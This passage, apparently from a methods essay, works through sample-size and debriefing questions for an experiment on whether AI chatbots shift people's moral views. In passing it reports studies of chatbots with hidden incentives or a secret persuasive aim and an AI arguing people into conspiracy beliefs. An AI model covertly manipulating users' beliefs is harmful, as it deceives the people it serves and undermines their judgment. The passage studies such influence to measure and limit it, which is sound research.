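which is about 1,160. Four dilemmas per person reduce the number, though not to a quarter, because someone who is unusually changeable on one dilemma will tend to be so on others. If the errors for the same person correlate at 0.2, the number falls to 40% of the original, or about 460.

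That would be enough if the system had the same effect on every dilemma. The four Leiden dilemmas suggest that it won't. Suppose the true effects vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 4 points. The squared standard error of the main score is then

396 / people per group + 4² / number of dilemmas,

where 396 combines the assumptions above. To have a 90% chance of detecting 3 points, this must be no more than about 0.86. With 40 dilemmas, the second term is 0.4, and the test needs about 870 people per group. With four dilemmas, the second term alone is 4, so no number of participants would be enough. Many experiments on moral advice have recruited hundreds of people to judge a handful of cases, and if they want to generalise to moral questions at large, more cases would often help them more than more people.

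Only half the participants give a first judgment, so each group needs about 1,740 people and the three groups need about 5,200. This is a large experiment, but smaller than several existing studies of political persuasion. The sample is large in large part because the effect being sought is small. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* assumes an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, or 6 points here, and calculates that 1,500 people give a 97.8% chance of detecting each planned contrast.

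Detecting the effects at follow-up would take a larger sample. If the effects have halved after four weeks and a quarter of participants have dropped out, each group would have to start with about 4,600 people who gave a first judgment for the study to have the same chance of detecting what remains. It may be better to keep the original sample and report the lasting effect with its margin of error, about 1.7 points either way. The researcher could then rule out a large lasting effect but could not show that the effect had disappeared.

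### Moving people's moral views for a test

An experiment that detects moral influence has changed some participants' moral views. Researchers studying persuasion usually warn participants in general terms and explain the rest later. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and used software that alerted the researchers immediately to unsafe conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, the consent form warned participants that it left out some details, and the researchers explained the incentives at the end. Teng and colleagues had ethics approval and signed consent, but their paper describes no debriefing about the chatbot's secret aim.

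A debriefing should reach everyone who talked to the system. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, debriefed even people who dropped out partway. Researchers should also check whether the debriefing works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants learned which products had been sponsored and could then reconsider whether to keep the book they had chosen or take cash. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) goes further. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants had a corrective conversation with another AI and rated their belief a third time.

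That remedy is harder to apply to moral judgments. A researcher can tell people that a conspiracy theory is false, but not that 30 was the right answer about Dana rather than 45. A corrective conversation would be another attempt to change their judgment, and someone who changed their mind for a good reason may not want to change it back. In a fairer debriefing, researchers would show people their own first judgment, the system's usual advice and the main considerations on each side, and correct any false claims the system had made. Participants could then give a final rating, whether or not it matched their first.

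Debriefing participants immediately would interfere with the follow-up, but waiting leaves them under an influence they may not recognise. With an ordinary assistant, the researcher has no secret instructions to reveal and can tell participants at the start that talking to it may change how they see moral questions, so it seems acceptable to delay the full debriefing until after four weeks. If the chatbot has a hidden aim, researchers should tell participants about it the same day, and the follow-up will then measure only the influence that remains after the explanation.

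The experiment can also affect people outside it. Cheng and colleagues asked for fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, but those conflicts were real, and a participant who becomes less willing to apologise affects a friend or partner who never agreed to take part. Invented cases like Dana's largely avoid this problem, but we learn less from them about how people take advice when they have something at stake.

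Not running the test also has a downside. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, and none of them formally consented to being exposed to its moral leanings. A few thousand informed volunteers who talk to the same assistant in a study are exposed to little that they wouldn't encounter at home. This justifies testing systems that people already use, but it gives much weaker support to building a new chatbot designed to change people's morals.
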